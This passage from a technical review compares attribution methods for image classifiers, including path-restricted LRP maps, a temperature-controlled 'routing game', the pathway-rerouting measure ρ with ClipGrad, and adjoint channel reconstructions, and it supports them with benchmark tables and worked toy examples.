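Chormai and colleagues also tested less extreme restrictions than a single channel, keeping more channels or directions on the first VGG-16 with LRP. In these tests, maps through the most relevant channels could also outperform maps through the whole layer. The researchers suggest that opposing signals in the full map hide features of moderate relevance. Lim and colleagues make a similar argument for leaving units out. Results on the other networks suggest that the benefit of restricting the map depends on the network and the attribution method.

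The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole layer into several groups of directions, called subspaces. It looks for subspaces that each have very high relevance in some images, while keeping the total relevance fairly even across them. For a photograph labelled "basketball", four subspaces produced separate maps of the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

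Chormai and colleagues scored the four maps together by removing the top patches of each in parallel. On the first VGG-16 with LRP, the area fell from 5.97 for the ordinary map to 2.81 with the learned subspaces. Four random subspaces already reduced it to 4.07, so about 60 per cent of the improvement did not require learning the subspaces. Part of the improvement may come from the test itself, since four maps can remove more patches per step than one. The further fall from 4.07 to 2.81 better supports the claim that the learned subspaces separate distinct pieces of evidence.

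A more direct test used a VGG-16 network that relied partly on Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons. One of the four subspaces captured the watermark. The researchers added such watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of other objects, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points from retraining the last layer on watermarked images. The subspace therefore contained much of the misleading evidence, but it also contained other contributions, so the researchers had to subtract only the excess.

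Restricting a map to a single direction can also make it harder to manipulate. Chormai and colleagues altered photographs of Tibetan terriers almost invisibly so that the photographs' LRP maps resembled the map of an unrelated image. Across 50 photographs, the part of each altered map that passed through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original map than to the attacker's target. Using more directions made the map more like the target. They tested this on one class in one network.

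### Attribution as a game played backwards

Masks either keep a channel or remove it. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a gradual alternative, in which every route stays open but the stronger ones receive more of the relevance. It treats LRP as the average result of a game between two players, one for the class and one against it. The game starts at the class score with the first player's turn and moves down the network:

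1. At an inactive unit, the player stops and the round ends. At an active unit, the player continues.
2. Chance decides whether the round follows the positive or the negative contributions to that unit. After a negative contribution, the turn passes to the other player.
3. The player whose turn it is picks a unit in the layer below, with a higher probability for larger contributions.
4. The round continues until it reaches a pixel or ends at a bias.

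A pixel's score depends on the difference between how often rounds reach it on the first player's turn and how often they reach it on the opponent's. The α and β of the LRP rule set the weights of the positive and negative branches. A backward pass gives the averages exactly, without playing the game thousands of times.

A temperature, τ, controls how strongly the players favour large contributions. If the available contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the probability of route i is

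pᵢ = cᵢ^(1/τ) / Σₖ cₖ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, and the game gives the αβ version of LRP exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so if three routes contribute 6, 3 and 1, their shares are proportional to 36, 9 and 1.

| Contribution | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 78% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |

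The effect grows with depth. If the same split occurs in three successive layers, the route that follows the strongest option each time receives 22 per cent of the relevance at a temperature of 1 and 48 per cent at 0.5. Raising the temperature to 2 spreads relevance more evenly, giving shares of 47, 33 and 19 per cent in a single layer.

As the temperature approaches zero, each player chooses only the largest contribution. If the game uses only the positive branch, it then follows a path with one unit per layer, which Lim and colleagues would call a one-way path. A low temperature is therefore a soft form of path restriction. It affects how the players divide the existing contributions, but not the network's activations or prediction.

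### Which temperature localises best

*Playing the Network Backward* tests the game on the transformer ViT-B/16 and on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the transformer game, the attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others, stay fixed at their values for the image.

The researchers chose each method's settings on 50 ImageNet photographs and measured the scores on 565 others. Using separate photographs avoids the doubt about how Lim and colleagues chose the width and depth of their paths. The main table uses the settings that gave the best localisation.

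The first column below shows the share of a map's weight that falls inside a hand-drawn mask of the object. Pixel flipping removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the area under the output curve over the first 20 per cent of the removal steps. The last column shows how much a map can change when the image changes slightly. Higher values are better in the first two columns, and lower values are better in the other two.

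| Map of ViT-B/16 | Weight on object | Pointing game | Pixel flipping | Maximum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| TIBAV | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 | 1.062 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
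| Routing game, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for 80 regions of the image. LRP-γ gives positive weights extra influence. AttnLRP and TIBAV are backward methods designed for transformers.

The game at a temperature of 0.4 put more weight on the object than any of the competing methods, and the lead was statistically significant. This version differs from the one at a temperature of 1 in other ways too, such as giving less attention to patches with uncertain signals. A separate comparison varied the temperature around the chosen settings. The weight on the object rose steadily as the temperature fell, from 0.461 at 1 to 0.723 at 0.3, which was the best localisation among the temperatures with published values. The gain seems to come mostly from favouring the dominant routes.

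Compared with the game at a temperature of 1, the low temperature worsened the pixel-flipping score, a measure of faithfulness, from 6.97 to 7.48 and made the map much more sensitive to small changes in the image. Settings chosen for faithfulness instead scored 6.78, still behind AttnLRP's 6.43. The pixel-flipping score did not improve or worsen steadily with temperature, so the best setting for localisation was not the best for faithfulness.

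The two results are compatible if the network uses some of the background. A higher temperature spreads relevance into the surroundings, which lowers the localisation score even when the surroundings influenced the prediction. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the mask. The better localisation is therefore good evidence that the strongest routes lead mainly to the object, but weak evidence that the weaker routes are noise.

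The game also localised objects better than LRP on the convolutional networks. On VGG-16, the game with its chosen settings put 0.685 of the weight on the object, compared with 0.613 for the best LRP rule, ε-LRP. On ResNet-50, the difference was small but significant (0.719 against 0.711 for LRP-γ). The LRP rules again did better on pixel flipping on both networks. Because these comparisons involve several settings at once, they are weaker evidence about the effect of temperature than the separate comparison on ViT-B/16.

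The settings chosen for the transformer also worked on Pascal VOC, another dataset, which contains photographs with outlined objects. On 2,743 examples, the game put 0.459 of the weight on the object, compared with 0.413 for TIBAV. The researchers had adjusted the competing methods to the new photographs but left the game's settings unchanged, so the earlier lead is less likely to have come from fitting the settings to ImageNet.

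### Different calculations behind similar maps

A map adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel but does not record which routes it took. Suppose three routes carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the relevance in one network, and 10, 30 and 60 per cent in another. If the first and third routes end at the same pixel, that pixel receives 70 per cent in both networks. The maps are identical, although the networks rely mainly on different routes.

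*Playing the Network Backward* measures this hidden difference with the Hellinger distance. If p and q are the probabilities of a route in the two networks, the distance is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q))

where the sum runs over all routes. It is 0 if the networks use every route equally often and 1 if they share no routes. In the example, the distance is 0.46, while the difference between the maps is zero.

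The parameter randomisation test described earlier used this distance. Two completely random networks still shared some routes, mainly short ones that stop at an inactive unit before reaching the image. When only the routes that reach the image were counted, the distance was close to its maximum of 1.

On all three networks, the settings chosen for localisation made the maps slightly more sensitive to the weights than ordinary αβ-LRP did, so favouring dominant routes reduced this problem but did not solve it. Comparing the routes directly gives more information. In further tests, for every network, at least one version of the game gave a distance between routes that could distinguish same-class image pairs from different-class pairs.

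## What insertion and deletion scores leave untested

Insertion and deletion scores measure only the network's output, so they cannot test whether a path-restricted map is right about which units produced that output. Two maps can have the same scores even if only one of them highlights what the network used.

The invented fox network from the discussion of pruning shows how this can happen. There, A is 3 for the face, B is 2 for the snow, C = A − 1 and D = B − A. D is inactive, so the class score, ReLU(C) + ReLU(D), comes entirely from the face.

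Suppose an insertion test starts from a canvas on which A and B are both zero. Restoring the face gives a score of 2 through C. Restoring the snow instead also gives 2, because A is still zero and D rises to 2. A map that ranks the face first therefore has the same insertion curve as one that ranks the snow first, and their deletion curves match too.

In *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) presented a method for raising faithfulness scores. Their revised paper, *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, uses the same kind of optimisation to demonstrate a problem they call pathway rerouting, in which the network assigns a partly restored image to the predicted class using features that did not support that prediction for the original photograph.

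### Optimising a map for insertion

Their optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), builds a map from five masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the image. Each mask gives every pixel a weight α between 0 and 1 and blends the photograph x with a plain reference image R:

blended image = α · x + (1 − α) · R

Starting with the smallest mask, EQO adjusts the weights over 100 steps to minimise

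−S(blended image) + β · |Σα − kN|

where S is the class score, N is the number of pixels, k is the share to keep and β is 0.1. The second term keeps the mask close to its intended size. A pixel's weight cannot fall from one mask to the next larger one, and the sum of the five masks is the map. A pixel with full weight in every mask scores 5, while one that enters only when half the image remains scores 3.

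This procedure does not require the pixels to act through the original features. Because each pixel has its own weight, the optimiser can also create faint patterns that activate the network, known as adversarial noise. Without further constraints, EQO had the highest insertion score in every setting that Zhang and Mcmillan tested, but its maps were fragmented. On 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, the largest connected patch contained an average of only 2.4 per cent of the pixels in the top fifth of the map.

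### Removing the channels behind the prediction

To detect rerouting, Zhang and Mcmillan first find the channels that support the prediction for the intact photograph. In the last convolutional block, they switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most, then the next, until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. They then repeat the insertion test with these channels at zero and compute

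ρ = insertion score without the channels / original insertion score

A high ρ means the score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction. In the fox network, C is the only such unit, and removing it lowers the photograph's score from 2 to 0. The calculation below uses the face and the snow as two equal steps, and the class score in place of a probability.

| Restored first | Curve with C | Area | Curve without C | Area | ρ |
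|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained EQO had a ρ of 0.793 with VGG-16 and 0.822 with ResNet-50. The other maps had values between 0.33 and 0.46. Every insertion curve ends with the complete photograph, which loses at least half its probability when the channels are turned off. A ρ near 0.8 is therefore possible only if the partly restored images depend less on these channels than the complete photograph does.

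Two controls support this reading. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG-16 barely changed any map's score, with ratios between 0.993 and 1.001. Zhang and Mcmillan also tested all nine combinations of three layers and three stopping points. Across these, ρ ranged from 0.726 to 0.916 for unconstrained EQO and was at most 0.658 for every other map.

However, ρ can also rise because an image activates the network more strongly. Suppose that after the removal, "fox" has a probability of 0.45 and two other classes have 0.275 each. If another image made all class scores five times as large, the softmax would give "fox" about 0.85, even though the channels contributed in the same proportions. Cosine similarity helps separate the two explanations because it compares patterns of activation regardless of their strength. In the last block of VGG-16, the similarity to the original photograph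 was 0.344 for unconstrained EQO and 0.537 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the values were 0.592 and 0.701. The pattern had changed as well as the strength, though less clearly on ResNet-50.

The black-image test gives more direct evidence that the optimiser can create features. Zhang and Mcmillan adapted the test from an earlier method, FGVis. They ran EQO on a completely black image and tried to make the network predict each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The reference was close to mid-grey, so the masks could add patterns in shades between black and grey. Unconstrained EQO produced the requested class in 94.7 per cent of attempts on VGG-16, 97.1 per cent on ResNet-50 and 99.5 per cent on the transformer DeiT-Small. The black image contained no features of these classes, so the evidence for them came from the masks.

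### Keeping hidden units near their original values

The remedy, ClipGrad, limits how the optimiser can change hidden units. Suppose a unit has a value of 2 for the original photograph and 2.5 for the current blended image. ClipGrad sets the gradient at that unit to zero if it would raise the value further, but lets the gradient pass if it would lower the value towards 2.

This version, value matching (VM), blocks movement away from the original value in both directions. A looser version, inactivated binary matching (IBM), only blocks increases in units that were inactive for the photograph. In the fox network, IBM would block the gradient that switches on D, so nothing would push the optimiser to favour the snow. The same kind of unit caused the problem in pruned paths.

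The tables compare the two versions with unconstrained EQO and five other maps. Extremal Perturbation also optimises a mask, but requires it to be smooth. The first table is for ImageNet.

| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, ρ | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.350 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
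| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| EQO with VM | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |

The second is for CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

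| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.339 | 0.082 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| RISE | 0.697 | 0.082 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.728 | 0.079 | 0.612 | 0.098 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.727 | 0.095 | 0.595 | 0.098 |
| EQO with VM | 0.724 | 0.072 | 0.634 | 0.054 |
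| EQO with IBM | 0.753 | 0.051 | 0.647 | 0.044 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.778 | 0.095 | 0.772 | 0.112 |

ClipGrad brought ρ back into the range of the other maps but lost part of the insertion gain. It also improved deletion, where unconstrained EQO was last or tied for last everywhere. A poor deletion score can therefore be a sign of high ρ, but a modest lead on insertion does not rule it out. On the bird photographs with VGG-16, unconstrained EQO led IBM on insertion by only 0.025, yet its ρ on 500 of these images was 0.736, compared with 0.459 for IBM.

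In the black-image test, VM and IBM produced the requested class in at most 0.4 per cent of attempts on every network where Zhang and Mcmillan tried them. A third version, which only stops units from falling below their original values, produced it in 95.2 per cent of attempts on VGG-16. Its ρ on that network was an unremarkable 0.424, so a low ρ does not rule out invented evidence.

The measure has other limits. Setting channels to zero can create states that never occur in the intact network, and replacing them with their average values sometimes gave ratios above one. On DeiT-Small, Zhang and Mcmillan removed image patches rather than channels, and the ratio no longer singled out unconstrained EQO, which scored 0.453 compared with 0.467 for AttnLRP, an ordinary backward method. They present ρ as a way to rank methods and give no threshold above which an explanation counts as wrong.

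### What a high score says about a selected path

An insertion test runs every partly restored image through the whole network, so the class probability can rise through units that a path-restricted map left out, as it did through D in the fox network. The pathwise explanation's high insertion scores show that its top-ranked pixels can restore the class, but not that they do so through the selected path. The least-relevant-first results for pathway gradient have the same limitation, because Khakzar and colleagues also measured the full network's output.

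Zhang and Mcmillan measured ρ for 16 maps on ImageNet, including their own, but none was path-restricted. Strong rerouting seems less likely for path maps than for unconstrained EQO. A path map is computed from one photograph's weights and activations, and no optimiser adjusts it pixel by pixel. The same is true of the gradient-based maps in the table, which all had a low ρ. Choosing a path's width and depth by insertion score would add some optimisation, but of two settings rather than thousands of pixel weights.

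Even a low ρ would not be conclusive, because Zhang and Mcmillan choose the channels without reference to any path. A more direct test would be to switch off the path's own units, repeat the insertion test, and compare the fall in score with the fall from switching off equally many random active units. If the two falls were similar, the highlighted pixels would have little special connection to the path.

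Optimising the output does not always lead to rerouting. Extremal Perturbation had a ρ of 0.368 on VGG-16, probably because a smooth mask cannot form fine patterns. The search methods of Gu and colleagues may also be less prone to rerouting, since they keep or remove whole image regions. One of them, TRACE, samples sets with a fixed number of regions, keeps the sets that give the highest class probability, and makes their regions more likely in the next round. Gu and colleagues call the results faithful based on the model's outputs. TRACE uses no hidden units, so it would rate the face and the snow in the fox network equally.

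### Partly blank images

A partly restored image can get a higher probability because of rerouting, or a lower one because it looks unfamiliar. The unfamiliar appearance may explain some of the differences between fine and coarse maps. Integrated gradients scored 0.926 on insertion with VGG-16 in Lim and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.098 in Zhang and Mcmillan's, where it came last. Lim and colleagues used ten classes and Zhang and Mcmillan used 1,000, and the two experiments may also have filled the missing pixels differently.

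Integrated gradients also had the best (lowest) deletion score in three of Zhang and Mcmillan's four settings. Its scattered pixels could explain both this and its low insertion score, since they look like noise on a plain canvas, and deleting them adds noise to the whole photograph. A narrow path at full depth also gives a fine, scattered map, so its scores may depend on the same effect.

The fill alone can change a score by more than most differences between methods. Zhang and Mcmillan generated and tested maps on 500 photographs, first with a plain reference and then with a blurred one. The insertion score rose from 0.487 to 0.628 for EQO with VM and from 0.682 to 0.888 for unconstrained EQO, so the unconstrained version scored higher with both references.

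Zhang and Mcmillan suggest that either of two proposed repairs might limit rerouting, but they tested neither. ROAD (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses imputation, which fills removed pixels with estimates. For example, a missing pixel between neighbours of 0.6 and 0.8 might become about 0.7 instead of 0. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2025) proposed perturbations that stay closer to the network's training data.

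Imputation could also change the ranking of methods for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. If 10 per cent of a photograph's pixels are restored and they are scattered across it, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels may bring back a blurred version of the whole scene. The same number of pixels in one solid patch would reveal much less. Restoring pixels in random order, with the same fill, would show how much a map gains from scattering alone.

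In some comparisons, the fill matters less. Elisha and colleagues obtained the same trends in their own scores with black pixels, blur and random noise. Those scores address another gap, which is that insertion and deletion do not test whether a map separates one class from a similar one. For a map that explains why the network chose class B over class A, they remove the top 10 to 90 per cent of pixels and compute the area under the curve of

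probability of A − probability of B

A high score means that the removed regions mattered to the choice between the two classes. The score would suit the photograph of a mantis that a network classified as a prison, and also the selection rule of Lim and colleagues, which compares a unit's contributions across classes.

### Cancellation between channels

Lim and colleagues leave units out partly because mixing supporting and opposing evidence makes a map harder to read. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports evidence that the mixing can be useful. In the convolutional networks Shu tested, channels with negative weights for a class helped cancel the background.

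Shu's method reconstructs the photograph separately from each channel of the last convolutional stage. It sends the channel's own activations backwards to the pixels, which is the same as taking the gradient of half the sum of their squares. At the input and wherever the resolution changes, a correction subtracts the signal's average, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. The network itself stays fixed. If Vᵢ is the reconstruction from channel i and wᵢ is that channel's weight for the class, the class reconstruction is

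Σ wᵢ · Vᵢ

Most single-channel reconstructions showed the whole scene, including the background. On the bird photographs with the network ConvNeXt-Base, a single shared pattern accounted for an average of 77.4 per cent of the reconstructions' energy, which is the sum of squared pixel values. Shu then split the class reconstruction into one part from the positively weighted channels and another from the negatively weighted channels. Only 42.5 per cent of the energy in each part lay on the bird, compared with 72.2 per cent when the two parts were added together.

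The sum of the positive and negative parts can be more focused on the object than either part alone. Suppose an image has two pixels, one on the bird and one on the background. The positive part is 3 on the bird and 4 on the background, and the negative part is 2 on the bird and −3 on the background. The bird then has 36 per cent of the energy (the sum of squared values) in the positive part and 31 per cent in the negative part. The sum of the two parts is 5 on the bird and 1 on the background, so the bird has 96 per cent of its energy. Keeping only the positive part here would make the picture less focused on the bird.

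If the same holds for gradient maps, a path that drops opposing channels could bring background back into the map. The experiment does not test this directly, because the corrections change the backward signal and because Lim and colleagues do not select units by the sign of a weight. Shu also found no such gain in the transformer ViT-B/16. The wide spread of the single-channel pictures comes partly from the method, since it appeared even with untrained corrections.

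### Smaller sets of channels

Shu also tested how many channels a classifier needs. The selection method first picks the channel whose response varies most across images, then repeatedly adds the channel with the most variation not explained by those already chosen. A near copy of a chosen channel therefore adds little, however strong it is. Shu then trained a new linear classifier on the selected channels.

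When Shu's selection kept only 10 per cent of ConvNeXt-Base's channels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 88.23 to 87.50 per cent. Keeping random channels instead gave 87.51 per cent. The choice mattered more when only 2 per cent were kept: accuracy was 82.20 per cent for Shu's selection, 80.72 for random channels and 80.17 for the strongest ones. Ranking channels by individual strength can therefore be worse than choosing at random, because several strong channels may carry the same information.

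These results show redundancy, but they are weaker evidence about cancellation. Training the new classifier can produce weights that again cancel the shared background within the smaller set of channels. A path-restricted map keeps the original weights, which training balanced across all the channels, so if the map drops one channel of a cancelling pair, nothing offsets the other.

Another experiment kept the original classifier. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by the share of their reconstruction's energy inside the marked area. The average probability of "Birman" over all the test photographs of that breed was 0.61 when Shu removed the top 70 per cent of channels, 0.83 when he removed the same share at random, and 0.88 when he removed it from the bottom of the ranking. The ranking thus identified channels that mattered to the class, although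 the test covers one breed and one marked photograph. The random removal also shows that the classifier can still give the correct class a high probability after losing most of its channels.

### High scores without full coverage

Shu turned the class reconstructions into attribution maps by taking the size of the signal at each pixel. On ConvNeXt-Base, these maps beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on both insertion and deletion. On insertion, they scored 0.134 higher than the best competitor for the bird photographs and 0.071 higher for Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs. On deletion, they scored 0.164 against 0.409 for the birds and 0.384 against 0.571 for Pets.

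Localisation results were mixed. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's mask, divided by the total area the two cover together.

| Map | Birds, pointing game | Birds, overlap | Pets, pointing game | Pets, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.614 | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.294 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.705 | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.245 |
| Score-CAM | 0.544 | 0.576 | 0.409 | 0.470 |
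| Shu's map | 0.888 | 0.319 | 0.460 | 0.428 |

Shu's maps emphasise edges and small parts, while Score-CAM tends to cover broad areas. If a bird occupies 1,000 pixels and a map highlights only 300 of those pixels, the map's highest point must lie on the bird, but the overlap is only 0.30. A path map that shows just a fox's eyes and ears would also score lower on overlap, even if the network used only those parts.

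The lead on deletion may be due to resolution rather than cancellation. All three competitors produce coarse maps, and in Zhang and Mcmillan's tests fine maps often had much better deletion scores than Grad-CAM. The lead on insertion is harder to explain by resolution, because the fine gradient maps scored badly on insertion in those tests. Shu included no other fine-grained map and did not measure ρ, so it remains unclear whether the highlighted pixels restored the class through the channels that originally supported it.
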